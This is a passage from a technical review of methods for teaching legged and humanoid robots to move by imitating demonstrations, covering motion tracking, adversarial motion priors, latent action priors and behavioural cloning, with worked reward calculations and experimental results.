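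The policy can depart from the reference motion when the reward also includes a task. The humanoid in the 2018 work learned to land from a 2-metre ledge using a clip of a landing on flat ground, and to follow a winding beam using a clip of walking straight. The simulated Atlas also learned to climb stairs from a walking clip, but its gait was awkward, and the researchers suspected that the clip didn't suit stairs.

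One response is to make it quick to produce a new clip for every skill. Sleiman, Li and colleagues (2026), at Boston Dynamics and the RAI Institute, a robotics laboratory, took this approach in *ZEST*, using clips from motion capture, phone videos and animation. Converting a video takes minutes and training takes about 10 hours on one graphics processor, so they could film a movement in the morning and run it on a robot that evening.

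Besides copying joint rotations, their retargeting keeps the robot's body from passing through itself or the floor, and it adjusts the size and timing of the motion together so that jumps stay consistent with gravity. For example, a person who spends 0.5 seconds in the air rises about 0.31 metres. For a robot two-thirds as tall, the scaled jump is 0.20 metres high and can last only 0.41 seconds. If the reference kept the original timing, the robot would have to stay in the air longer than gravity allows for a jump of that height.

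ZEST replaces the phase variable with the next pose and speed in the clip. The policy outputs corrections to the reference joint angles. The reward combines exponential tracking terms with a survival bonus and penalties for abrupt commands, high joint accelerations, and exceeding joint or torque limits. ZEST doesn't need labels for when each foot should touch the ground. Training starts more episodes from the parts of the clip where the policy fails most often. For difficult moves, the simulator also applies a supporting force and torque to the robot's trunk and withdraws them as the robot improves.

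Sleiman and colleagues ran 23 motions on three real robots: the 100-kilogram Atlas, the smaller Unitree G1 humanoid and the four-legged Spot. When walking, Atlas rolled from heel to toe, almost straightened its knees and landed quietly. On average, its joint angles differed from the reference by 0.057 radians, or about 3 degrees. The robots also performed cartwheels, an army crawl and backflips.

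Some of the animated clips for Spot and Atlas included movements that the robots could not fully perform. The policies departed briefly from the reference and still completed the skill. For Bora's leg lift, by contrast, the closest achievable motion left out the lift. An imperfect reference can therefore be useful if a nearby achievable motion keeps the reference's essential contacts.

The G1 also climbed onto and off a 0.75-metre box without any sensor to locate the box. It succeeded in all five attempts in each direction from nearly the same starting position. It succeeded in every trial that started within the range used in training, which was 10 centimetres forwards or backwards and 0.3 radians (17 degrees) of rotation. Beyond that range, it succeeded only occasionally.

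ZEST can therefore use a wider range of clips, but its policies remain closely tied to the clips they learn from. Every hardware skill had its own policy, and the researchers didn't test motions outside the training set. The method also assumes a flat floor that isn't slippery. The quiet, natural walk is encouraging, but its efficiency is unknown because the researchers reported tracking errors on hardware without energy use or impact forces.

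### Training on the clip and the task together

In *Generalizing from References using a Multi-Task Reference and Goal-Driven RL Framework*, Wang, Mungai and colleagues, also at the RAI Institute, tried to make the policy less dependent on the reference motion. Their policy for the G1 receives only the robot's own state and the position of a target, such as the middle of a box, and never the reference clip or a phase variable.

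The same policy trains on two tasks. In the imitation task, the robot starts from a state in the clip, the target comes from the clip, and the reward depends on how well the robot tracks the clip's motion. In the second task, the starting state and target are random, and the reward depends only on progress towards the target and reaching it in the right position. Both tasks also include a survival bonus and penalties for jerky or strenuous movement. Each skill uses one reference motion from a single-camera video, plus a mirror image for the two skills that begin with walking.

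Training begins mostly with imitation and shifts towards the random targets as tracking improves. Let λ be a number that rises from 0 to 1 with the quality of the tracking. The probability of practising imitation is then

p = (1 − λ) × p₀ + λ × p₁,

where p₀ is the starting probability and p₁ is a lower final one. If these were 0.9 and 0.3, for instance, a robot halfway through the shift would practise imitation 60% of the time. As λ rises, the simulator also withdraws a supporting force like the one in ZEST.

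From ordinary starting positions in simulation, this policy succeeded in every trial of three skills. The harder test moved the start by up to 2 metres forwards or backwards and 1 metre sideways, and turned the robot by up to 45 degrees. For climbing down, the changes were smaller because the robot started on top of the box. The success rates were as follows:

| Training method | Walk and jump onto box | Walk and climb onto box | Climb down |
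|---|---|---|---|
| ZEST, with the box's position added | 17% | 57% | 90% |
| Hand-written task rewards, no clip | 54% | 53% | 91% |
| Imitation task only, clip not given to policy | 27% | 53% | 70% |
| Both tasks | 62% | 76% | 98% |

Under the ZEST policy, a robot that started too close to the box sometimes tried to jump backwards to line up with the clip, and lost its balance. Removing the clip from the policy's inputs was not enough to solve this. The imitation-only policy did somewhat better than ZEST at the jump but worse at climbing down. Most of the improvement came from adding the second task. The comparison is demanding for ZEST because its original box-climbing policies trained with much smaller changes in starting position.

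Without the imitation task, the policy had no clip to follow. It rushed through the two walking skills in about 2 seconds, compared with about 10 in the reference, and jumped straight off a box roughly 50 centimetres high instead of climbing down. When Wang and colleagues used their own simple target reward without imitation, the policy never got onto the box. Another policy, trained on both tasks from the start without the gradual shift away from imitation, also failed completely at the two skills that end on top of the box. From ordinary starting positions, though, it climbed down in 96% of trials.

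On hardware, the G1 walked up to the box before jumping if it started far away, and jumped immediately if it started close. It also performed several skills in a row. These trials were demonstrations without reported success rates. The robot relied on motion-capture cameras for its position, each main skill had a separate policy, and hand-written rules chose the next target.

Training on random targets may also bring back some unnatural gaits, because that task's reward doesn't require natural movement. The policy's input doesn't indicate which task it is practising, so it has to satisfy both rewards in states that the two tasks share. In states far from the clip, only the smoothness and effort penalties constrain how it moves. For the walk and jump, the average joint error relative to the clip rose from 2.26 at ordinary starts to 3.34 at the more varied ones. Some of that increase is necessary,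 since a robot that starts closer to the box should take fewer steps, but the joint error can't separate sensible changes like this from a worse gait.

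## Adversarial motion priors: learning a style reward from examples

An adversarial motion prior (AMP) scores each small movement by how closely it resembles the demonstrations as a whole, so the robot doesn't have to follow a clip's timing. The score comes from a second neural network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the policy's motion from the demonstrated motion while the policy learns to make that harder.

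### From imitation learning to robots

Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) introduced the underlying method, GAIL, which trains a policy from an expert's recorded behaviour without any task reward. The simplest approach, behavioural cloning, trains the policy to output the expert's action in each recorded state. But small errors carry the policy into states the expert never reached, where it makes larger errors. GAIL instead trains a discriminator on state-action pairs and rewards the policy for pairs that look like the expert's. On a simulated humanoid, GAIL equalled the expert with every amount of data tested, whereas behavioural cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

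The expert in these tests was another trained policy, so its actions were recorded. Motion capture shows how a dog's legs moved, but not the motor commands that would move a robot's legs the same way. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) removed the need for recorded actions by using state transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states.

*AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) combined this idea with a task reward to control animated characters. The demonstrations for one humanoid were 56 clips of eight people moving around, totalling 434 seconds. The humanoid learned to walk at about 1 metre per second, jog at about 2.5 and run at about 4.5, although the reward didn't specify when to change gait. With separate clips of walking and punching, it learned to walk up to a target and punch it, without the motion planner that tracking methods usually need to choose the right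 clip for each moment.

Tracking was still better at copying a single clip. Peng and colleagues compared AMP with the tracking reward from *DeepMimic* on 20 clips, and tracking gave the smaller pose error on 18 of them. For walking, the average error was 1.8 centimetres with tracking and 3.0 with AMP, after correcting for differences in timing.

Two groups applied AMP to real robots in 2022. Escontrela and colleagues used the A1, and Vollenweider, Bjelonic and colleagues used a four-legged robot with wheels on its feet (*Advanced Skills through Multiple Adversarial Motion Priors in Reinforcement Learning*).

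### The training loop

Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy controls the simulated robots, and the software records each transition with its task reward.
2. The discriminator gives each transition a score, D, which the software converts into a style reward.
3. The software adds the task and style rewards, each multiplied by its weight.
4. The discriminator trains on equal-sized batches of transitions from the demonstrations and from the policy. Its target score is +1 for the demonstrations and −1 for the policy.
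5. PPO updates the policy to increase the combined reward.

The style reward is

style reward = max[0, 1 − 0.25 × (D − 1)²].

| Discriminator score, D | Style reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 0 |

The discriminator learns by minimising a loss with three terms:

average over demonstrations of (D − 1)²
+ average over the policy's transitions of (D + 1)²
+ (w/2) × average over demonstrations of (slope of D)²

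The first two terms are squared distances from the target scores. Suppose a movement makes up a share p of the demonstrations and a share q of the policy's motion. Leaving out the third term, the best score for that movement solves p(D − 1) + q(D + 1) = 0, so

D = (p − q) / (p + q).

A movement that only the policy makes, such as rapid shaking, scores −1 and earns no style reward. A movement that is equally common in the policy's motion and the demonstrations scores 0 and earns 0.75, so a policy that imitated the demonstrations perfectly would earn 0.75 per step. The full reward of 1 goes to demonstrated movements that the policy doesn't yet make.

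Peng and colleagues chose this least-squares loss because GAIL's discriminator can stop giving useful feedback. GAIL passes the raw score through an S-shaped curve to get a probability, and the curve flattens towards 0 and 1. In the version they describe, raw scores of −6 and −5 give rewards of about 0.002 and 0.007, so a policy that has made real progress gains almost nothing. With the least-squares version, the reward is steepest where the imitation is worst. Raising D from −1 to −0.9 adds 0.0975 to the reward, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.0025. (In theory, the loss also makes training minimise the chi-squared divergence between the two sets of transitions.)

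The third term, the gradient penalty, flattens the score around the demonstrations. Without it, the score may still be rising at a movement the dog made, so the policy gains reward by overshooting that movement. The discriminator then learns to give the overshoot a lower score, and the two networks can oscillate. When Peng and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, removing this penalty did the most harm. Performance fluctuated widely during training, and the final motions had visible flaws.

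The slope in this penalty is with respect to the discriminator's inputs, such as joint angles. Escontrela and colleagues use the same symbol for these inputs and the network's weights, so someone who implements the formula as printed could penalise the wrong slope.

### Training on 4.5 seconds of a dog

The A1's demonstrations show a German Shepherd pacing, trotting, cantering and turning on the spot. To transfer this motion to the robot, Escontrela and colleagues used inverse kinematics, which calculates the joint angles that put the feet in the right places. They then worked out speeds from the differences between frames. At the policy's rate of 30 steps per second, the 4.5 seconds of data contain only about 135 transitions.

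They trained on 5,280 simulated robots in parallel. Each round collected 24 transitions from each robot, 126,720 in total, and trained both networks on this batch five times. They set the gradient penalty's weight, w, to 10. Training took 4 billion steps, or more than 31,000 rounds. That is about 27 times as many steps as Rudin and colleagues used to train ANYmal with a hand-written reward, although the robots and tasks differ. AMP saved the work of tuning 13 style terms, but it used a lot of computation.

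### Why vibrating no longer pays

The reward weights determine whether an exploit is still worthwhile. At a command of 1.2 metres per second, the vibrating gait earned 0.066 more for velocity tracking than the AMP gait, assuming that the velocity term has a weight of 1 within the task reward. After multiplying by the task weight of 0.35, only 0.023 is left. Each point of lost style reward costs 0.65, so vibrating pays only if it loses less than

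0.023 / 0.65 ≈ 0.036

of style reward per step. If the AMP gait has a score of 0 and earns 0.75, the vibrating gait would have to earn at least 0.714, which requires a score of about −0.07. The discriminator would have to rate violent shaking as almost as dog-like as the trained gait.

A policy might find a way of shaking that scores well at first. But that shaking would then fill the training batches, and the discriminator would learn to score it closer to −1. A fixed hand-written penalty can't adapt to an exploit its designer didn't foresee.

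Putting less weight on style weakens the protection. If the weights were 0.8 for the task and 0.2 for style, the vibrating gait could lose about 0.27 of style reward and still earn a higher total reward. *Push the Limit* (2026), which trained a full-sized humanoid to sprint, uses those weights so that style doesn't override speed, but it scales the style reward differently and keeps some hand-written penalties. *DAMP* (2026), another humanoid system, adjusts the balance between task and style dynamically.

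Hand-written penalties are common in robot versions of AMP. Vollenweider and colleagues, for example, penalised torque, joint speed and joint acceleration in all their tasks. Escontrela and colleagues used only the task and style rewards, so their results on the A1 robot are clearer evidence that a learned style reward can replace hand-written penalties altogether.

### Speeds that the data does not contain

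Suppose a clip shows a dog trotting at 1 metre per second and the commanded speed is 1.2. If the robot steps faster to match the command, it gets further and further ahead of the clip, and its error under a tracking reward grows. AMP's discriminator doesn't receive the time or the command as input. Slightly faster steps still produce transitions close to the demonstrated ones, so the robot loses only a little style reward, and the reward for matching the commanded speed can make up for it.

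The A1 could therefore match speeds and turning rates that were missing from the dog data. The physical robot changed from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres per second, and it followed a course with sharp turns.

This flexibility has limits because the body's velocity is one of the discriminator's inputs. Peng and colleagues used different sets of clips to train their humanoid to move at target speeds between 1 and 5 metres per second. On a scale from 0 to 1, the task return was 0.90 with clips of walking, jogging and running, 0.63 with running alone and 0.46 with walking alone. The humanoid never ran and couldn't reach the faster speeds when trained only on walking clips, and it couldn't match the slower speeds when trained only on running clips. The A1 probably benefited from having several gaits in its data, even though each clip was short.

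### A discriminator that becomes too accurate

Early in training, the policy moves so unlike the demonstrations that the discriminator can easily separate the two. If the discriminator scores every transition from the policy at −1, the style reward is always zero and can't show the policy which movements are closer to the demonstrations. A small data set adds to the risk, because a large network can memorise its 135 transitions. Starting episodes from the dog's poses should help, since some of the policy's early transitions then begin in realistic states.

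Vollenweider and colleagues found that training the discriminator too fast or too slowly relative to the policy made the style harder to learn. They used a fixed number of updates for each network and acknowledged that this might not be the best strategy. To keep the discriminator from overfitting to the policy's latest batch of transitions, Peng and colleagues also trained it on transitions from earlier rounds.

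*Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) discusses another remedy, basing the loss on the Wasserstein distance, which roughly measures how far the policy's movements would have to shift to match the demonstrations. This distance can therefore reflect progress even when the two sets of movements don't overlap. *Push the Limit* instead bounds the discriminator's scores and applies the gradient penalty to the policy's transitions as well as the demonstrations.

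The sprinting humanoid also found a way to exploit the style reward itself. When that reward could be negative, the policy learned to end episodes early so that it would stop losing points. The final version is

style reward = exp(tanh(α × D)) − exp(−1),

where α controls how quickly the reward responds to the score. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the reward lies between 0 and about 2.35 before weighting. Ending an episode then never saves the policy any style reward. The original AMP formula avoids the same problem by setting negative values to zero.

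### Copying one clip or blending several

A policy trained on varied demonstrations may learn only a few of them, a failure known as mode collapse. Peng and colleagues report that a character can ignore clips that would suit its task better than the ones it imitates.

An ideal discriminator would discourage the policy from using only one of the gaits in the data. Suppose the data contain four gaits in equal shares and the policy uses one. That gait makes up a quarter of the data and all of the policy's motion, so its discriminator score is (0.25 − 1)/(0.25 + 1) = −0.6 and its style reward is 0.36. Using all four gaits equally would give a reward of 0.75. But a real discriminator may be much less sensitive to how often each gait occurs. A single gait may also be a local optimum if awkward mixtures of two gaits score worse.

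Even with a single clip, training can get stuck. One humanoid that was supposed to copy a front flip learned to shuffle forwards without falling. A tracking method can end the episode when the robot strays too far from the clip's current pose, but AMP can't do this because it has no specific pose to compare the robot against at each moment.

Vollenweider and colleagues note that when several clips suit the same task, the policy may learn the easiest style or a hybrid of several. The operator also can't select a style. Their Multi-AMP method gives each style its own data and discriminator. The policy receives a label for the desired style, and only that style's discriminator supplies the style reward.

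They trained one policy to walk on four legs, duck under a table, and stand up and drive on its hind wheels. The walking data came from another learned policy and the ducking data from trajectory optimisation, while standing up relied on hand-written rewards. Because standing up was the hardest skill, five times as many simulated robots practised it as each of the others. Compared with a policy trained only to stand up, the combined policy needed about 300 more training rounds to reach its best performance on that skill, but it then did equally well. It also ran on the real robot.

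Later systems give the discriminator similar information in other ways. *Learning Multi-Skill Legged Locomotion Using Conditional Adversarial Motion Priors* (2025) uses one discriminator that also receives a code for the skill, such as walking, running or jumping, so it can give a low score to a realistic walk when the command is to jump. *T-GMP* (2026) gives its discriminator a map of the ground's height so that a humanoid can learn different styles for different terrain. *Push the Limit* returns to separate discriminators. But sorting clips by skill brings back some of the manual work that the original AMP avoided.

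### Faults outside the discriminator's inputs

The style reward can only penalise a fault that changes the discriminator's inputs. For the animated characters, these inputs were the speed and rotation rate of the pelvis, the joint angles and speeds, and the positions of the hands and feet. When Peng and colleagues left out the velocities, a humanoid that was supposed to roll along the ground tended to hold a fixed pose on the ground instead. The poses alone weren't enough for it to learn the roll reliably, even though two consecutive poses should in principle reveal how fast the body is moving.

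A discriminator that judges only short transitions can also miss faults in the longer movement. According to Vollenweider and colleagues, a policy may oscillate between two states unless the task reward pushes it onward. Each small movement can look like part of a demonstration even though the robot never completes the whole action. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives its discriminator five-step sequences, which should make such loops easier to detect. It also uses separate discriminators and data for walking and for getting up after a fall.

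The inputs listed above also omit motor torque and the force under each foot, which is a more serious gap for a real robot. Two robots can move their legs in nearly the same way while one presses much harder on the ground, just as Solo8 could match its bounding reference with all four feet on the floor. AMP could detect the A1's vibration because it involved high joint speeds as well as large torques. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) adds a reward based on the robot's dynamics because the style reward only teaches a pattern of movement.

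### Finding data that suits the robot

Demonstrations from a person or an animal may include transitions that the robot can't physically reproduce. The discriminator can then always distinguish the policy's motion from the demonstrations, however good the policy becomes. Peng and colleagues found that the discriminator still guided the policy well for many motions. Most specific tasks also lack suitable data, and Vollenweider and colleagues point out that producing it takes up some of the time saved on tuning rewards.

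The researchers had no recording of their robot sitting down from its hind legs. A policy trained with hand-written rewards sat down in simulation by falling forwards onto its outstretched front legs. On the real robot, the impact pushed the knee torque past the safety limit. They therefore recorded the robot standing up and played the recording backwards as a demonstration.

Reversing a motion leaves its accelerations unchanged, so apart from friction, the reversed motion needs about the same forces. The front feet leave the ground gently when the robot stands up, so they touch down gently in reverse. With the reversed demonstration, the robot squatted to lower its centre of mass before tipping forwards, and landed more softly. Vollenweider and colleagues also switched off the task reward briefly after the command to sit, because a reward for a level body would otherwise have made the robot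 hurry and depart from the demonstrated style.

In *PALO*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2025) also generated demonstrations with the robot itself. They first trained an A1 on flat ground using a reward with hand-written style terms, then used recordings of its gait as AMP data for training on slopes, stairs and obstacles. The final policy ran on a real A1 without further training. The robot can certainly perform the recorded gait, at least on flat ground, but someone still has to tune the first reward, and any flaw in that gait becomes part of the style.

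Motion data from flat ground can conflict with the task on rough terrain, since a robot has to lift its feet higher to climb stairs. AMP allows the robot to depart somewhat from the data. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) uses a style reward to encourage a six-legged robot to walk on alternating sets of three feet, without forcing it to copy the demonstrations exactly.

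In *Motion Priors Reimagined*, Zhang, Miki and colleagues (2025) adapted flat-ground animal motion to rough terrain. They avoided AMP because its training is unstable and prone to mode collapse. Instead, they used a tracking reward to train a low-level policy to walk, pace and canter on flat ground, then froze it. A second policy learned to choose among these movements and add a residual action to each of the robot's 12 joints. It received a reward for reaching a goal and a penalty on the squared residual actions.

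They tried six weights for that penalty, from 100 down to 0. If every residual action is 0.2, the squares add up to 0.48, so a weight of 100 subtracts 48 points per step, while moving towards the goal at a commanded 1 metre per second earns only 5. Their final settings list a weight of 0.1, which subtracts about 0.05. Weights above about 10 made high steps and steep slopes harder to cross. With weights below about 0.001, the robot often reached the goal but no longer moved like the animals, even on flat ground.

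In simulation, with realistic sensor noise and a goal 5 metres away, the final policy succeeded in 84 of 100 trials up stairs with 25-centimetre steps, 90 up a 24-degree slope, and 75 on random boxes with high obstacles. The real ANYmal-D, a newer version of ANYmal, also crossed stairs and blocks and walked around obstacles with a smooth gait, though the researchers report no success rates for hardware.

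For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy from scratch with nearly the same rewards but without the animal motions. It could cross difficult terrain, but it tended to jump and had a higher cost of transport. They say that extra penalties on vertical movement might have corrected this, so the comparison shows only that the prior reduced the need for tuning. Avoiding AMP didn't rule out mode collapse, because the second policy could still rely on a single gait and use the residual actions to adapt it to the terrain.

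## Building demonstrations into the actions the policy can take

Penalties, tracking rewards and AMP all change how much reward a motion earns, but they have little effect on which motions the policy tries at first. PPO normally adds separate random noise to each joint's command, so a robot with 12 joints explores mostly by twitching, and a style reward can't favour a coordinated step until the robot happens to produce something like one. A designer can instead use the demonstrations to shape how the policy's outputs are converted into motor commands, so that even a random output moves the joints in a combination that resembles part of a real gait.

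### A small decoder in front of the motors

Hausdörfer, von Rohr and colleagues (2024) call this a latent action prior in *Synergistic Action and Style Priors for Learning Legged Locomotion* (earlier titled *Latent Action Priors for Locomotion with Deep Reinforcement Learning*). The demonstrations have to include the robot's commands as well as its motion, so plain motion capture won't work. However, the method needs very few demonstrations. For each robot, the researchers used one steady gait on flat ground, with 10 transitions for a simple two-legged runner, 92 for the A1 and 212 for a humanoid.

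The prior comes from an autoencoder, a pair of small networks trained together. For the A1, the encoder compresses each demonstrated command from 12 numbers, one per joint, to 6, and the decoder turns those 6 back into 12. Training minimises the squared difference between each command and its reconstruction, and penalises compressed values outside −1 to 1. The compression loses little because a walking robot's joints move together. In every data set, half as many numbers as joints accounted for more than 95% of the variation in the commands. The A1's decoder has only 240 parameters and trains in minutes.

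Hausdörfer and colleagues then freeze the decoder, D, and train the policy with PPO. At each step, the policy outputs a latent action a_l, which passes through the decoder, and a residual action a_r, which doesn't. The robot executes

a = (1 − w_a) × D(a_l) + w_a × a_r,

where w_a is a fixed weight between 0 and 1. Suppose commands range from −1 to 1 and the decoder outputs 0.6 for a knee. With w_a = 0.1, the decoder contributes 0.54 and the residual can add or subtract at most 0.1, so the knee's command lies between 0.44 and 0.64. With w_a = 0.5, the decoder contributes 0.3 and the command can be anything from −0.2 to 0.8.

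The researchers set w_a to 0.1 for most robots and to 0.5 for the humanoid, which is less stable. Setting it to zero hindered learning on the A1. The A1's episodes started in random states and included disturbances, but a recording of steady trotting contains no commands for recovering from a stumble.

The reward is short. The task reward has a weight of 0.67, and a single imitation term has a weight of 0.33:

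imitation = exp(−sum of squared joint-angle errors)

This is a simplified version of the *DeepMimic* reward, and it needs the same phase variable.

### Good postures in the wrong order

Hausdörfer and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds. The action prior sped up learning and raised the final task reward on all the benchmark robots, compared with PPO without a prior. On two of the robots, the policy earned more task reward than the demonstration itself, so the decoder didn't limit the robot to the demonstrator's performance.

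They also compared how closely the A1's hind-leg joints followed the demonstration when the policy controlled motor torques directly in simulation:

| Training method | Typical joint error (radians) |
|---|---|
| Imitation term only | 0.52 |
| Imitation term, with commands centred on a standing robot | 0.31 |
| Action prior only | 0.17 |
| Action prior and imitation term | 0.05 |

With the action prior alone, the error was only about 10 degrees, yet the leg oscillated rapidly around a static pose instead of stepping. The decoder was trained on individual commands and has no information about their order. A policy can therefore alternate between two commands from a good trot, which produces vibration like the A1's in the earlier experiment. The imitation term corrects this because it compares each posture with the demonstrated posture for that moment.

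The action prior makes the imitation term more useful. If all 12 joints were off by 0.52 radians, the imitation term would be 0.04, and reducing the error by 0.01 radians would add 0.005. At an error of 0.17 radians, the term would be 0.71, and the same reduction would add 0.029, about six times as much. The prior moves the policy close enough to the demonstration that further improvement noticeably raises the reward. This probably helps explain why combining the two worked with every imitation weight from 0.1 to 0.5, while the methods without the action prior got much worse as that weight fell.

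A decoder with 12 latent numbers for 12 joints worked at least as well as one with 6, so the benefit didn't depend on compression. Hausdörfer and colleagues conclude that it comes from learning which joint commands go together. But the decoder also learns the typical size of each joint's command, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

On the humanoid, adding the imitation term did not improve on the action prior alone. The humanoid's demonstration came from another learned policy, which was trained without penalties to smooth its movement and walked in a brittle, unnatural way. The researchers suspect that this gait was a local optimum that was hard to reproduce and offered little benefit even if reproduced. A latent action prior can't correct a bad demonstration, and it makes that demonstration's commands the easiest for the new policy to try.

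### Demonstrations from a language model

Hausdörfer and colleagues had no recorded commands for the Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, so they asked a language model to design a gait. They used Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model now several generations old. The prompt specified the type of gait, the order of the footfalls, a range of speeds and a roughly level body. It also listed the quantities to adjust, such as step length, step height and stepping frequency.

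The model wrote a program that moves each foot along a fixed path and calculates the joint angles this requires. It ran the program in simulation, read measurements such as speed and foot contacts, and adjusted the gait until it met the requirements. A person then watched the result and decided whether to accept it. On average, one gait took 10 rounds, two human interventions and 30 to 45 minutes. The program doesn't react to what happens to the robot, so it couldn't cope with a push. But it only has to run for a few strides on flat ground to supply 112 to 120 transitions.

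A flaw in a scripted gait is visible within seconds, whereas with *Eureka* nobody could see the gait that a reward produced until a full training run had finished. However, the designer still writes by hand much of what would otherwise go in a reward, such as the footfall pattern and the level body, but puts it in the prompt instead.

The method produced walking, trotting and stair-climbing gaits in simulation, and the trained policies kept the footfall patterns of the scripted walk and trot. Training took about an hour on one graphics card. The researchers also ran the trotting policy on a real Go2. They could steer the robot indoors and outdoors, and it withstood disturbances and crossed rough ground, but they report no success rates or energy use.

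The real robot worked without further penalties when the policy set joint angles 50 times a second. When the policy set torques directly, 500 times a second, the motors vibrated until the researchers added a penalty on abrupt changes in its output. The imitation term could hardly have prevented the vibration, because it scores only joint angles, and even strong torques barely change those if they alternate quickly. For a freely moving joint, the movement shrinks with the square of the torque's frequency, so a torque that alternates 50 times a second moves the joint only a hundredth as far as the same torque at 5 times a second.

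### Fifteen hours of synthetic running

In *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), a group led from KAIST, a South Korean university, applied the same idea with far more data. They used trajectory optimisation on a two-dimensional model of HOUND, their 45-kilogram four-legged robot, to generate 180,000 short trots and bounds at speeds from −2 to 7 metres per second. The data cover 15.5 hours of motion and took about 8 minutes to produce. The optimiser calculates forces as well as positions, so the data include the motor torques for each moment.

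They trained an encoder to compress three consecutive moments of motion into 16 numbers, and a separate decoder for each gait to turn those numbers into 12 torques. (The encoder is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, hence the name APT-RL, for Action Pretrained Transformer-based Reinforcement Learning.) With the decoders frozen, PPO trained a policy that outputs the 16 latent numbers, a choice of gait twice a second, and a 12-number "auxiliary" action that shifts the joint targets of an ordinary PD controller:

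torque = decoder torque + 80 × (default angle − current angle + 0.2 × auxiliary action) − 2 × joint speed

A decoder torque of 40 newton-metres therefore has the same effect as moving the joint's target by 40/80 = 0.5 radians. An auxiliary output of 1 moves the target by 0.2 radians, which is equivalent to 16 newton-metres of torque. The policy needs the auxiliary action because the two-dimensional data contain no sideways hip movement or obstacles. When HOUND jumped over a log, the decoder supplied most of the torque during the approach, and the auxiliary action's share grew as the jump began.

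In simulation on high steps, the complete policy succeeded in 94.6% of trials. When Kang and colleagues switched off the decoder torque, success fell to 2.9%. They conclude that the auxiliary action can't replace the decoder. However, they removed the torque from a policy that had trained with it, and most controllers would fail if they suddenly lost their main source of force. The test shows that this policy relies on its decoder, but it doesn't show that a policy trained without one would fail.

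Their comparison with separately trained policies is more informative. A PPO policy trained without demonstrations, but with all the hand-written style terms, had a similar cost of transport to APT-RL, and its success rate varied widely between terrains. An AMP policy trained on the same flat-ground data succeeded about as often as APT-RL on flat ground but had a higher cost of transport on all three terrains tested. Kang and colleagues suggest that AMP keeps pulling the robot towards flat-ground motion, even on terrain that requires a different motion. When they added their hand-written style terms to AMP, the policy trained on trotting data almost never got over the hurdles. They took much of AMP's set-up from earlier work, so a version tuned for these terrains might have done better.

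Exploits are still possible. The auxiliary action can counteract the decoder, and on harder terrain the policy chose latent actions outside the range of the original data, where the decoder's output may not resemble any demonstration. Much of the protection against vibration comes from ordinary penalties. If all 12 auxiliary outputs flipped between −1 and 1 at every step, the published smoothness penalty would be 2.4 per step, more than the 2.0 available for perfect velocity tracking. The same flipping in the 16 latent numbers would incur a penalty of about 1.0.

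Kang and colleagues found that the robot performed reasonably in simulation without any style terms, but they used nine for the real robot, including terms for foot clearance, dragging feet and body shaking. With these, HOUND covered 1.1 kilometres of campus and 340 metres of forest, using its cameras and laser scanner to choose its own gait. It leapt over a 60-centimetre step at a peak speed of 4.25 metres per second.

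### Corrections to a fixed reference

A residual action can also work without a decoder, with the base command coming from a recorded motion, as it did for Bora's humanoid, or from an existing controller. This gives the robot a reasonable gait from the start of training, but the base command continues regardless of what happens to the robot. If a foot catches on a root while the reference is swinging that leg forward, the correction has to cancel the swing before it can do anything useful. With a latent action prior, the policy can choose a different latent action instead.

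In benchmark tests by Hausdörfer and colleagues, having the policy add corrections to a reference motion, known as residual actions, gave mixed results. This helped on several robots but kept the policy close to the demonstration, which limited its reactions. For torque control, the researchers followed DecAP, a 2023 method that starts with help from a position-based policy and gradually withdraws it. Training collapsed because the same torque from the learning policy had different effects as the help faded, so what the policy had learned early on no longer applied. The researchers were applying another group's method, with fewer training samples than such methods often get.

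Kang and colleagues tested residual actions on top of fixed trotting and bounding policies. These policies could already run on flat ground, which gave the robot a head start, but the robot tracked speed less accurately than with APT-RL and did not progress to terrain as difficult. It also fell more often when the researchers switched gaits at random. The two policies had been trained separately, and neither had learned to take over from the other mid-stride.

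### Cloning first, and the drift back

Behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to copy the demonstrator's commands, can provide a starting point for reinforcement learning rather than a permanent part of the controller. Cloning alone wasn't enough for the A1, because the policy followed the demonstration for the first few frames and then diverged.

In *PreCi*, Jung, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested cloning as a first stage on Digit, a full-sized humanoid. Their expert was a conventional controller that plans each footstep by treating the robot as a pendulum. Because errors usually build up in cloning, they kept adding states to the training data and recorded the command the expert would give in each. They then continued training with PPO and a four-term reward for tracking velocity, limiting torque and keeping the trunk steady.

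During the second stage, the policy lost part of the expert's gait. Digit swung its feet inwards, which reduced the sideways motion of its body and so improved the tracking reward. The narrower stance did little harm on smooth slopes in the training simulator, but it made Digit trip over its own feet on uneven ground and in the real world.

To prevent this, Jung and colleagues kept the expert's advice in the training loss:

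loss = PPO loss + w × (expert's action − policy's action)²

This cloning term is separate from the return, unlike an imitation reward, so it pulls the policy's output towards the expert's in every state the robot visits, whatever happens afterwards. In 2017, DAPG (demonstration-augmented policy gradient) had already used cloning to train the policy first, then included a cloning term during reinforcement learning. *Learning Modular Robot Locomotion from Demonstrations* (2022) used the same sequence to train one policy for legged robots of several designs.

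With a fixed weight, the term also holds the robot to the expert's mistakes. The pendulum model assumes that the body stays at a constant height, so Jung and colleagues reduced the weight whenever it didn't:

w(state) = w × exp(−vertical speed² / σ)

If σ were 0.04, for example, the expert's advice would have full weight while the trunk stayed at a constant height and 37% weight when it rose or fell at 0.2 metres per second. The robot gains no reward by bouncing to reduce this weight, because the term is not part of the return.

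The researchers compared these methods on a 14-degree slope in a second simulator, which is closer to the real Digit, and then on hardware:

| Method | Speed error on the slope | Top speed on hardware (m/s) | Crossings of a slippery board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 34.4%, fell every time | 0.5 | 0 of 3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 54.1%, fell every time | Too inaccurate to measure | 0 of 3 |
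| Cloning first | 30.7% | Stopped at 1.0 for safety | 2 of 3 |
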